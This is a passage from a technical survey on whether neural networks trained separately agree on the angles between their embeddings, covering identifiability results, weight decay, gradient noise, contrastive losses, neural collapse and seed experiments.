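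For earlier layers, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, reach a stronger conclusion by assuming more. Suppose two networks have the same outputs, and the later layers of each preserve distances exactly. The distance between two embeddings then equals the distance between the corresponding outputs, which is the same in both networks. So the embeddings can differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift. If the later layers distort distances by a factor of up to $1+L$, the embeddings match after such a transformation, up to an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$. This square root grows quickly, from 0.14 for a distortion of 1% to 0.46 for 10%, and the error also includes constant factors that do not depend on the model.

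Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is hard to test, though several common training techniques push networks towards it. Much of the theorem's result comes directly from this assumption, which rules out stretches such as $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. Later layers that preserve distances would no longer do so if they also had to apply the inverse to undo the stretch.

### Nearly identical outputs

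Two training runs never give exactly the same probabilities. Linear identifiability is therefore useful in practice only if *nearly* identical outputs imply a nearly linear relation between embeddings. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that this depends on how one measures closeness. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

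$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)},$$

averaged over inputs. Reducing cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, is equivalent to reducing the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's.

Nielsen and colleagues construct two models that are close in KL divergence but have very different embeddings. In the first, the embeddings of each class cluster around the direction of that class's output vector, and all output vectors have the same length $\rho$. The second model swaps the output vectors among the classes and moves each cluster with its vector. In two dimensions, this puts the clusters in a different order around a circle. For some reorderings, no linear map carries the first set of embeddings to the second.

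Both models still give the right class the highest probability for every input. Increasing $\rho$ makes both more confident, so their probabilities converge even though the embeddings don't change. When Nielsen and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation, never rose above 0.001.

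The construction works because the KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely labels, whereas the proof of linear identifiability may use the logarithm of any label's probability. Suppose one model assigns the label "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a photograph of a cat, and another assigns it one in a trillion. The logarithms differ by about 14, but the label adds only about 0.00001 to the KL divergence.

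Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in real networks when they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so they performed equally well but did not have nearly identical outputs. Two dimensions also force the ten clusters into a ring, which wider layers do not.

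A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaces the KL divergence with a distance between logits. Let $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ be the two models' logits, each shifted to add up to zero. The squared logit distance is

$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x) - u'(x)\|^2,$$

which counts unlikely labels as much as likely ones. They proved that

$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{m\,\mu},$$

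where $m$ is the dimension of the embeddings and $\mu$ is the $m$-th largest variance of the logits along their principal directions. Close logits therefore guarantee a nearly linear relation, as long as the logits vary appreciably in all $m$ directions.

A small KL divergence gives such a guarantee only if both models assign every label a probability of at least some $\tau$, and even then the guarantee is weak. The upper bound on the squared logit distance is $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

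The difference matters in distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues tested this on images of birds. A linear classifier could recover attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's embeddings with 92% accuracy. The accuracy was 72% or 75% for students trained to match the teacher's logits, depending on the version of the loss, but only 6% for students trained on the KL divergence, where guessing would give 3%. All the students identified the bird classes about equally well. However, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained on the KL divergence itself, so the latter may have done worse partly because their training was less successful.

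Even perfect agreement in logits would leave angles undetermined, since a gauge change does not affect the logits at all.

### How a regulariser can fix the angles

A regulariser is a term added to the loss to discourage some solutions, such as those with large weights. It can remove gauge freedom if it depends on more than the outputs. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyses this effect in matrix factorisation, a method for recommending films or products that is simple enough to solve exactly.

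The data form a matrix $X$ with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates $X$ by $XAB^\top$, where the rows of $B$ are the item embeddings and the rows of $XA$ are the user embeddings. Steck and colleagues compare two common training objectives:

$$\|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\,\|AB^\top\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right).$$

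The first depends on $A$ and $B$ only through their product. Replacing $A$ by $AD$ and $B$ by $BD^{-1}$, for any invertible diagonal matrix $D$, leaves it unchanged but alters the cosine similarities. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of $D$ makes the cosine similarity between any two different items zero. Another choice gives very different similarities but exactly the same predictions.

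The second objective penalises the two sets of embeddings separately. Suppose a one-dimensional user embedding $a$ and item embedding $b$ must multiply to 4. The penalty $(ab)^2$ is then 16 for every choice of $a$ and $b$. The penalty $a^2 + b^2$ is 8 for $a = b = 2$ but 17 for $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, so minimising it makes the two embeddings equal. In more dimensions, the second objective determines the embeddings up to a rotation, which makes the cosine similarities unique.

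The second penalty resembles weight decay, a common way of keeping a deep network's weights small. The first is equivalent to a form of dropout, which trains a model on inputs with random parts missing. Steck and colleagues note that models trained with the first penalty often predict held-out data better, so a model can predict well even when its angles are poorly determined. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, different choices of $D$ produced very different tables of item similarities from the same trained model.

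Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique similarities from the second objective are also the most meaningful ones. This matters less for relative representations, which only require the angles to match between two networks.

### Training on unit-length vectors

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training embeddings with plain inner products and then comparing them by angle. Keeping every embedding at length 1 during training rules out a stretch, because a stretch would change the lengths. Bouhsine accepts that rescaling the embeddings to length 1 after training does not help, because a stretch has by then changed their directions. A relative representation of an ordinary classifier has the same problem, since cosine similarity discards lengths only after training.

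Bouhsine's proof that unit length removes the freedom has a gap. If stretching axis $i$ by a factor $s_i$ keeps an embedding $b$ at length 1, then

$$\sum_i (s_i^2 - 1)\,b_i^2 = 0.$$

Positive and negative terms can cancel, so Bouhsine's conclusion that every term must be zero does not follow. Take four items with embeddings $(\pm1, \pm1)/\sqrt2$, and multiply the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$. The embedding (0.71, 0.71) becomes (0.87, 0.50), which still has length 1, and so do the other three. But the right angle between (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) shrinks to 60 degrees. The predictions stay the same if the user embeddings, whose length Bouhsine does not constrain, have their coordinates divided by the same factors.

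If the embeddings are varied enough, a linear map that keeps them all at length 1 must be orthogonal. A linear map $V$ keeps a unit vector $x$ at length 1 exactly when $x^\top(V^\top V - I)\,x = 0$. This is one linear equation in the entries of the symmetric matrix $V^\top V - I$, which has $d(d+1)/2$ independent entries in $d$ dimensions. With that many independent equations, the matrix must be zero, so $V$ is orthogonal. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) use this condition in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* for models that embed images and text together. In the example above, the four items give only two independent equations, and a fifth at (1, 0) would supply the third. In 512 dimensions, meeting the condition requires at least 131,328 embeddings, fewer than many training sets contain. Bouhsine's conclusion therefore holds for sufficiently varied data,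 provided the two models already differ by a linear map.

Contrastive learning is the main method that trains on unit-length embeddings. Its loss pulls together the embeddings of matching inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and pushes other pairs apart. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, an encoder that minimizes this loss recovers the hidden factors behind the data up to an orthogonal map and a rescaling. Neither changes angles, so two such encoders would agree on the angle between any two embeddings.

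One demanding assumption, as Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) show in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, is that the matching pairs vary all the hidden factors, so that any input can in principle be paired with any other. Cropping or recolouring a photograph never turns a cat into a dog, so typical training pairs can violate this condition. When they do, an encoder that distorts the angles between the hidden factors can achieve a strictly lower loss than any encoder that preserves them.

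But two runs might still learn the same distorted geometry. Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, where repeated runs agree, from structural identifiability, where they also recover the factors behind the data. Relative representations need only statistical identifiability.

### Should anyone trust angles?

Because of gauge freedom, $h$ and $Vh$ can serve the same function equally well. Cain concludes that cosine similarities and nearest neighbours are properties of the chosen coordinates, not of the function the model computes. Cain recommends using quantities that no invertible linear map can change, or fixing the coordinates by a standard rule such as whitening. Cain also presents CKA as a way to reduce the dependence on coordinates, but an invertible linear map that stretches the embeddings unevenly can still change it.

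Whitening does remove the ambiguity. Suppose two networks' centred embeddings satisfy $h' = Vh$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $h$, so that $\Sigma' = V\Sigma V^\top$ is that of $h'$. The map between the whitened embeddings $\Sigma^{-1/2}h$ and $\Sigma'^{-1/2}h'$ is $Q = \Sigma'^{-1/2}\,V\,\Sigma^{1/2}$, and

$$QQ^\top = \Sigma'^{-1/2}\,V\Sigma V^\top\,\Sigma'^{-1/2} = I.$$

So $Q$ is orthogonal, and relative representations computed after whitening agree even if the original networks differed by a stretch. This is a good argument for the whitened similarity that Svendsen and colleagues use. But whitening gives every direction equal weight, including those that contain mostly noise. In Cain's digit network, the variances along different directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening magnified the weakest direction about 49 times relative to the strongest.

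Kornblith and colleagues had argued in 2019 against discarding this information about scale. They observed that networks trained from different random weights have similar large principal components, though gauge freedom would let them differ. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their large components and two that agree only in their small ones. Scale also affects training. In linear models, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a layer's embeddings changes what the next layer learns first.

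As Cain points out, a network's outputs do not fix the angles between its embeddings. But training is more likely to reach some of the networks that compute the same function than others. If it consistently favours one geometry, for instance because of weight decay or gradient noise, separate runs can still agree on the angles.

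## Theory: how training settles the angles

A linear autoencoder is simple enough that we can calculate which of the equivalent geometries training reaches. Its encoder is a matrix $E$ that turns an input $x$ into the embedding $Ex$, and its decoder is a matrix $W$ that turns the embedding into the reconstruction $WEx$. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives the matrices that training produces. Under plain gradient descent, they depend on the random initial weights.

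### The linear autoencoder

When the latent space has fewer dimensions than the input, the best reconstruction keeps the leading directions that PCA finds. This determines the product $WE$ but leaves the usual gauge freedom, since replacing $W$ and $E$ with $WV^{-1}$ and $VE$ gives the same product for any invertible $V$.

Take one dimension first, with inputs of variance 1. The matrices are then single numbers $e$ and $w$, and the loss is $(1-we)^2$. Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, they change at the rates

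$$\dot e = 2w(1-we), \qquad \dot w = 2e(1-we).$$

Multiplying the first equation by $e$ and the second by $w$ makes the right-hand sides equal. So $e^2$ and $w^2$ always grow at the same rate, and $e^2 - w^2$ keeps its initial value, which we can call $\lambda$. Training ends when $we = 1$, and substituting $w = 1/e$ gives

$$e^2 - \frac{1}{e^2} = \lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^2 = f(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda + \sqrt{\lambda^2+4}}{2}.$$

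In more dimensions, gradient flow conserves the matrix $C = EE^\top - W^\top W$, the imbalance between encoder and decoder. Shi and colleagues proved that if gradient flow reaches the minimum of the loss, then for each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the initial imbalance, the encoder multiplies squared lengths along some direction by $f(\lambda)$, where $f$ is the same function as before.

Suppose there are two latent dimensions and the eigenvalues are 1.5 and −1.5. The square root is 2.5 in both cases, so the factors are 2 and 0.5, and lengths change by $\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$. If the stretches run along the coordinate axes, (1, 1) becomes (1.41, 0.71) and (1, 0) becomes (1.41, 0). The cosine similarity between the two vectors rises from 0.71 to 0.89, and the angle shrinks from 45 degrees to 27. A run that starts with a different imbalance ends with different angles.

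The training data do not appear in $f$, so more data can't make the runs more similar. Shi and colleagues proved that two runs with independent random initial weights almost surely end with a CKA below 1. They also bounded the probability of a CKA close to 1, and their bound does not depend on the training samples.

Weight decay changes this. In one dimension it adds a penalty on $e^2 + w^2$, which favours $e$ and $w$ of equal size, as with the user and item embeddings of Steck and colleagues. In more dimensions it forces $EE^\top = W^\top W$, so the imbalance ends at zero wherever it began, and every run on the same data reaches the same Gram matrix. Tying the weights, so that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, has a similar effect, because the two matrices stay transposes of each other only if $V$ is orthogonal. Small initial weights also help, because they make the initial imbalance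 small, gradient flow keeps it small, and $f(0) = 1$.

Even without any of these, the runs all keep the same subspace of the data, so they agree perfectly under a measure that ignores invertible linear maps. An input also keeps the same $k$ nearest neighbours if the gap between the $k$-th neighbour and the next one exceeds the largest distortion that the difference in stretching can cause. In ordinary data, that gap is usually only a few percent.

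### Tests of the theorem

Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders with four latent dimensions on artificial 16-dimensional data, in which four dimensions varied much more than the rest. They compared the two runs of each pair on 256 new inputs. A pair passed if its CKA was at least 0.99, the runs shared on average at least 95% of an input's ten nearest neighbours, and the distances met a similarly strict limit.

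With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs passed any of these tests at 256, 4,096 or 65,536 training samples, nor did any of 500 pairs trained on the exact distribution. With weight decay, tied weights or small initial weights, at least 47 of 48 pairs passed every test at 4,096 samples or more. At 256 samples, no procedure produced agreement on neighbours or distances. Each run drew its own samples, and with only 256 the runs presumably learned different subspaces.

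The sizes of the stretches also matched the theory. With steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, the ratio of the largest to the smallest squared stretch had a median of 4.66, close to the predicted 4.67. With weight decay, the ratio was 1.033, as predicted.

The score of 0 out of 48 exaggerates the disagreement because the thresholds were strict. At 65,536 samples, the gradient descent runs still had an average CKA of about 0.85 and shared about 72% of their nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that the average disagreement at this size would lie within the 95% interval for unlimited data, but it fell just outside on two of the three measures. That failure is little evidence that the true averages differ, because under their own plan, the test had less than an even chance of passing even if they were equal.

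Few people train networks with plain gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, and Adam, a popular variant, also adapts the step size for each weight. Both change the imbalance during training. In the autoencoder, SGD reduced the ratio of squared stretches to 1.19 and Adam reduced it to 1.54. With unlimited data, 322 of 500 pairs trained with SGD passed the CKA test, compared with 172 of 500 trained with Adam. Without weight decay, both optimisers removed much of the distortion, but not enough for reliable agreement at these thresholds.

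Shi and colleagues then studied image classifiers trained on CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of small images in the style of CIFAR-10. They ended each network with two consecutive matrices. The first produces nine numbers, which serve as the embedding, and the second turns these into the outputs, so the theorem's gauge freedom reappears between the two. For each training procedure, they compared 96 pairs of runs. They counted a pair as agreeing if its embeddings differed from each other no more than the outputs of two trial runs had.

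With 250,000 training images and weight decay on the two matrices, all 96 pairs agreed on both distances and neighbours. Without weight decay, 65 pairs agreed on distances. Starting with weights a tenth of the usual size raised this to 82, which fell short of the reliable agreement Shi and colleagues had predicted. Momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent that carries part of each step into the next, probably caused the shortfall. Training with momentum raised the imbalance of the networks with small initial weights about 700-fold.

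They had also predicted that neighbours would disagree without weight decay, but all 96 pairs agreed. The test was very lax, because the trial runs had differed so much that sharing 16% of neighbours counted as agreement. The outputs of two runs shared only 19% of their neighbours on average.

A second experiment trained the two final matrices by nearly exact gradient flow and the rest of the network in the usual way. The initial imbalance now persisted through training and added to the disagreement on distances, as the theorem predicts, though only about a fifth as much as the imbalance that momentum creates. Removing the initial imbalance was not enough to make the networks agree reliably. Shi and colleagues tried a balanced start and a small start at two training set sizes, and only the small start with 250,000 images gave reliable agreement.

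The small size of the effect helps explain why the predictions failed. In the first experiment without weight decay, the squared distances in two runs differed by about 0.2 of their average value, and the stretch between the final matrices accounted for only about 0.02 of that. Most of the difference arose because the two runs had learned somewhat different functions, and no choice of gauge can remove that difference. The experiment measured the gauge freedom of only one layer, so we can't infer from it how much the earlier layers contribute.

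### Noise in stochastic gradient descent

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, identify SGD noise as another influence on the geometry. The hypothesis is that different models converge on one shared representation. They study a deep linear network, a chain of trainable matrices, placed between two fixed invertible matrices that stand in for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may have different depths, widths and fixed matrices, and may receive different versions of the data, $Z_A x$ and $Z_B x$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are invertible matrices. The labels are $y = V^*x + \epsilon$, where $V^*$ is the mapping to learn and $\epsilon$ is random noise independent of the input.

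Earlier work had found that SGD with a small learning rate $\eta$ behaves approximately as if it minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example and $\nabla\ell$ its gradient with respect to the weights. Even when the average loss is at its minimum, single examples still pull the weights in different directions, and the second term penalises settings where these pulls are strong. As $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, the penalty only decides between weights that already minimise the loss.

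Gauge freedom between neighbouring matrices leaves many such weights, but their gradients differ. Enlarging the embeddings along some direction enlarges the gradients of the weights after the layer, which multiply those embeddings, and shrinks the gradients of the weights before it. The sum of the two is smallest at a balance point. If $h$ is the layer's embedding and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, the balance condition is

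$$\mathbb{E}[hh^\top] \propto \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

Let $B$ be the whole map from the original input to the layer, so that $h = Bx$, and let $A$ be the whole map from the layer to the output. At the minimum the network has learned $V^*$ exactly, so its only error is the label noise, and $g$ is proportional to $A^\top\epsilon$. With $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_\epsilon$ for the second moments of the input and the noise, the two conditions on the layer are

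$$B\,\Sigma_x B^\top \propto A^\top \Sigma_\epsilon A \qquad\text{and}\qquad AB = V^*.$$

These determine $B$ up to a rotation and a scale. They do not contain the fixed matrices or the transformation of the input, so both networks arrive at the same geometry. This conclusion is stronger than agreement between repeated runs because it covers networks with different architectures. Ziyin and Chuang report that experiments on deep linear networks confirm it.

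They also list six things that break the alignment.

| Departure from the theorem | Why the geometries can then differ |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | It balances the sizes of the weights, and these depend on how the input was transformed |
| Gradient flow | Without noise, the initial imbalance between neighbouring layers persists |
| Transformed labels | The mapping and the noise both change, and both appear in the two conditions |
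| A saddle point or local minimum | The network has learned only part of the mapping |
| Different information in the inputs | Each network can use features that the other never sees |
| A very steep minimum | SGD becomes unstable before it can settle at the aligned solution |

The proof also requires errors to be independent of the input, a condition Ziyin and Chuang mention in a footnote. This may be the hardest condition to meet in practice, because most trained networks make larger errors on some inputs than on others. The autoencoder of Shi and colleagues doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions, because its target is the input itself with no added noise. The incomplete agreement between its SGD runs therefore doesn't contradict the proof.

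The theorem also departs from real networks by giving every layer the same geometry, since its two conditions are the same for every layer. In real image networks, Kornblith and colleagues could use CKA to match layers to their counterparts almost without error, which would be impossible if all the layers had the same geometry.

Part of the argument does carry over to larger models, because the balance of gradients holds wherever two weight matrices affect the loss only through their product. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the attention layers of transformers. These layers compare two tokens by multiplying their vectors with a query matrix and a key matrix, and the result does not change if we insert $M$ and $M^{-1}$ between the matrices. Here too, gradient noise can determine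 which version of each matrix training reaches. But this determines the geometry of the queries and keys, not of the embeddings that pass from layer to layer.

### Why weight decay can help or hurt

In Shi and colleagues' autoencoder, weight decay makes separate training runs agree, while Ziyin and Chuang prove that it breaks alignment. Both results are correct because the setups differ. Shi and colleagues give both runs data from the same distribution in the same form, whereas Ziyin and Chuang transform the input differently for each network.

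A network with two layers is enough to see the difference. Let the task be to output a two-dimensional $x$, whose coordinates are independent and have variance 1, with label noise of the same kind. Network A receives $x$ itself. Network B receives $x$ with its first coordinate multiplied by 4. If the embedding is $(b_1x_1, b_2x_2)$ and the input multiplies coordinate $i$ by $z_i$, the first layer needs the weights $b_i/z_i$ and the second needs $1/b_i$. Weight decay then minimises

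$$\sum_i \left(\frac{b_i^2}{z_i^2} + \frac{1}{b_i^2}\right), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b_i^2 = z_i.$$

Network A therefore embeds $x$ as $(x_1, x_2)$ and network B embeds it as $(2x_1, x_2)$. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ is 0.71 in A and 0.89 in B. The two similarities would have been equal if both networks had received the same version of the input.

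The gradient penalty, by contrast, is $p/b_i^2 + q\,b_i^2$ for each coordinate, where $p$ and $q$ depend on the data as a whole but are the same for both coordinates. So $b_1 = b_2$ in both networks, and the angles match despite the different inputs.

These examples suggest that weight decay should help when someone trains the same network on the same data several times, but could hurt when two models receive their input in different encodings, such as text in two languages. Most training combines weight decay with gradient noise, and Ziyin and Chuang note that the two kinds of balance often conflict, so the result may lie between the two.

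Weight decay also acts in nonlinear networks. A ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled without changing the network's outputs, and weight decay favours the scaling that gives the two sets of weights equal norms. This fixes the scale of each unit but does not make two runs learn the same units.

### Two contrastive losses

The loss function can also determine whether distances agree, even when each loss has a single best solution. Shi and colleagues proved this for contrastive learning in a model with a finite set of inputs. Each pair of inputs has a true cosine similarity $K$, and the two inputs occur together with probability proportional to $\exp(K/t)$, where the constant $t$ is the temperature.

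One learner uses InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss that trains a network to pick an input's true partner out of a group. Its embeddings end up with inner products that match the *logarithm* of how much more often two inputs occur together than by chance. The logarithm cancels the exponential, so the learner recovers $K$. The other learner uses the spectral contrastive loss, which makes inner products match that ratio itself. After rescaling its embeddings to unit length, their cosine similarities are

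$$K' = \exp\!\left(\frac{K-1}{t}\right).$$

With a temperature of 0.5, two inputs at a true angle of 60 degrees end up 68 degrees apart, and two at 90 degrees end up 82 degrees apart. A larger $K$ always gives a larger $K'$, so both learners have all the distances in the same order and the same nearest neighbours, but their relative representations contain different numbers. Replacing each similarity with its rank among the anchors would make the representations match, but would discard the actual angles.

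Shi and colleagues computed the solutions numerically. With about 17 billion examples each, the two learners in 94 of 96 pairs ranked all the distances among eight test inputs in exactly the same order. No pair agreed on the distances themselves, even with 64 times as much data, whereas two learners with the same loss agree on them as the data grow.

Changing the temperature of InfoNCE is less harmful. Halving it turns every similarity $K$ into $K/2 + 1/2$, so a right angle becomes 60 degrees. Up to a rotation, the new embeddings are the old ones shrunk and shifted by a constant along an extra axis. Centring removes the shift, so relative representations change only if they use uncentred embeddings.

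Results in image networks did not match the theorem. When Shi and colleagues trained networks on 500,000 CIFAR-5m images with the two losses, even the nearest neighbours differed in all 64 pairs. Applying the best increasing function to the distances removed only 15% of the difference left after a linear fit, when in theory it should have removed all of it. However, the spectral loss was unstable at every learning rate they tried, so they confined its embeddings to a sphere, which makes it slightly different from the loss in the theorem.

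### Very wide networks

In a very wide layer, averaging can make the angles agree without any help from weight decay or gradient noise. Divide the inner product of two embeddings by the number of units $N$, and it becomes an average over units:

$$\frac{1}{N}\,h(x)\cdot h(x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} h_u(x)\,h_u(x').$$

In a network with random weights, the units of a layer are independent draws from one distribution, given the inner products in the previous layer. Each entry of the Gram matrix is an average over these units, so it approaches a fixed number as $N$ grows. *Flexible Infinite-Width Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) sets out this argument layer by layer. In the limit, the Gram matrix at each layer is a fixed function of the inputs, so two networks can have completely different weights and still have the same angles.

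For a layer of ReLU units with random Gaussian weights and no biases, two inputs at an angle $\theta$ get embeddings with cosine similarity

$$\frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Perpendicular inputs therefore have a cosine similarity of $1/\pi$, or 0.32, in every sufficiently wide network. The value typically varies between networks by about 0.07 with 100 units and 0.007 with 10,000 units. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analyses how wide a deep network must be for its initial Gram matrices to be close to their limits.

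All this describes networks before training, and we can't infer what they will learn from their agreement at that stage. In the simplest infinite-width limit, training doesn't change the hidden Gram matrices. In another limit, with a different scaling of the weights, the network does learn features. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) describes this limit using Gram matrices that change during training but do not depend on the random initial weights. Two infinitely wide networks of this kind, trained in the same way on the same data, would have the same angles at every moment of training.

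This also explains why the linear autoencoder is a hard case. Shi and colleagues gave it four latent dimensions, too few to average out the randomness of the initial weights. But the limit depends on the activation function, the depth and the training procedure, so it doesn't explain why networks with different architectures would agree.

### Classifiers late in training

Neural collapse is another reason that angles agree across classifiers. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described this pattern in 2020. It appears when training continues long after a network classifies all its training examples correctly. At the last hidden layer, the embeddings of each class move towards their average, and the class averages move to equal distances from one another, which completely determines their angles.

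To calculate them, subtract the overall average and scale the $K$ class averages $\mu_i$ to length 1. With classes of equal size, the averages add up to zero. If every pair has the same cosine similarity $c$, then

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i \mu_i\Big\|^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

For ten classes this cosine is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees. Any two collapsed networks have the same Gram matrix up to scale, whatever their architecture, so their centred embeddings differ only by an orthogonal map and a rescaling.

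Neural collapse also accounts for dimensions that linear identifiability doesn't cover. When a classifier has few classes, its outputs leave many embedding dimensions unconstrained, but in a collapsed network the embeddings don't vary in those dimensions. Ten equally spaced class averages span nine dimensions, which is consistent with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that two copies of their CIFAR-10 network shared a subspace of roughly ten dimensions.

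It also suggests why the two-dimensional classifiers of Nielsen and colleagues disagreed. At most three points in a plane can be equally far from one another, and the symmetry of the task doesn't determine which of the ten classes become neighbours on the ring. The same problem arises on a larger scale in language models such as GPT-2, because equally spaced averages for $K$ classes need $K-1$ dimensions and these models have far more tokens to predict than dimensions.

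The agreement that neural collapse produces contains little information. In a fully collapsed network, an input's similarity to an anchor is 1 if they belong to the same class and −0.11 if they don't, so a relative representation records only the predicted class. That is enough to attach one network's classifier to another network's encoder, but it wouldn't help with a task that depends on differences within a class. Neural collapse also doesn't apply to autoencoders, which have no classes.

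### Is implicit bias the explanation?

Moschella and colleagues attributed the constant angles to the implicit biases of optimisation. In the linear autoencoder, however, the implicit bias of plain gradient descent preserves the random imbalance of the initial weights, which makes the angles differ between networks. The angles agree if training uses weight decay, an explicit penalty, or if the architecture ties the weights. Small initial weights also work, but momentum can undo their effect.

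Gradient noise fits the description better, since it is an implicit bias in the strict sense, and in deep linear networks it provably leads to one geometry. But that proof describes the end of a very long training run. Ziyin and Chuang stress that letting the learning rate go to zero before training has finished gives a different result from doing so afterwards, and if training stops early, the penalty may have had little effect on the network.

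The explanations make different predictions. If weight decay is responsible, switching it off should make repeated runs less alike. If averaging over units is responsible, wider layers should agree better, and if neural collapse is responsible, agreement should be strongest near the output of a classifier. Neither averaging nor neural collapse can explain the experiment that introduced the subject, in which autoencoders with only two latent dimensions and no class labels produced nearly the same arrangement of embeddings in every run.

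*Representation biases* (2025) suggests that the runs might also agree merely because networks converge mainly on the features that are easiest to learn, which dominate their embeddings whether or not the computation depends on them most. The same few directions would then account for most of every vector's length, so cosine similarities would match even if the weaker directions differed from run to run. More optimistically, the paper suggests that networks might agree because they face real constraints, for example on which solutions they can compute efficiently or which ones learning tends to reach. Whitening the embeddings helps separate these explanations, because it should remove most of any agreement that depends only on a few dominant features.

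## Controlled experiments: one network trained from different seeds

A training run draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. If only the seed changes, the network gets different initial weights and sees the examples in a different order, but the data, architecture and loss stay the same. The original claim about angles describes this case. Theory doesn't settle how closely two such runs should agree, because that depends on weight decay, gradient noise, layer width and the task.

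### How closely two runs agree

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from three seeds on CIFAR-100 and compared the embeddings just before the output layer. For each coordinate, they correlated its values in two networks across the test images. The average correlation was 0.003, close to zero. They then used half of the test images to find the orthogonal map that best carries one network's embeddings onto the other's (Procrustes alignment). On the other half, the average correlation rose to 0.813. Overfitting can't explain the rise, because the map wasn't fitted to those images.

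A correlation of 0.813 means that one network's rotated coordinates account for roughly two thirds of the variance in the other's. Measures that need no alignment gave similar results, with an agreement of 0.823 for the distances between images and a CKA of 0.852. The two geometries are close but not identical. Stretching of the latent space and slight differences in the functions the networks learned could both contribute to the remaining difference, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

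On some tasks, changing the seed changes the angles substantially. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports this for networks that learn addition and modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The cosine similarities between the numbers' embeddings followed a wave pattern whose frequency varied across ten seeds.

On some tasks, angles can differ between seeds even when the data and modelling choices are the same. For example, a network that learns addition on a twelve-hour clock can place the numbers around a circle in steps of 30 degrees, so that 0 and 1 are neighbours with a cosine similarity of 0.87. It can also use steps of 150 degrees, which puts 0 and 1 almost opposite each other, with a similarity of −0.87. Both circles have a separate place for each number, and adding a number is a rotation in both. Nothing in the task favours either circle, and no linear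 map turns one into the other.

### Swapping encoders and decoders

To test agreement between seeds, Moschella and colleagues trained autoencoders and variational autoencoders on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A variational autoencoder also pushes its embeddings towards a fixed distribution during training, so that the decoder can turn almost any vector into a plausible image. Half of the networks passed ordinary embeddings of 500 numbers to the decoder, and the other half passed relative representations with 500 anchors. They trained each network from five seeds, then connected the encoders to decoders from other seeds without further training.

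The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions, in thousandths.

| Network | Embeddings | Decoder | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Ordinary | Own | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Autoencoder | Ordinary | Swapped | 97.8 | 120.5 | 86.7 | 97.2 | 100.6 |
| Autoencoder | Relative | Own | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
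| Autoencoder | Relative | Swapped | 2.8 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 8.2 |
| Variational | Ordinary | Own | 1.3 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
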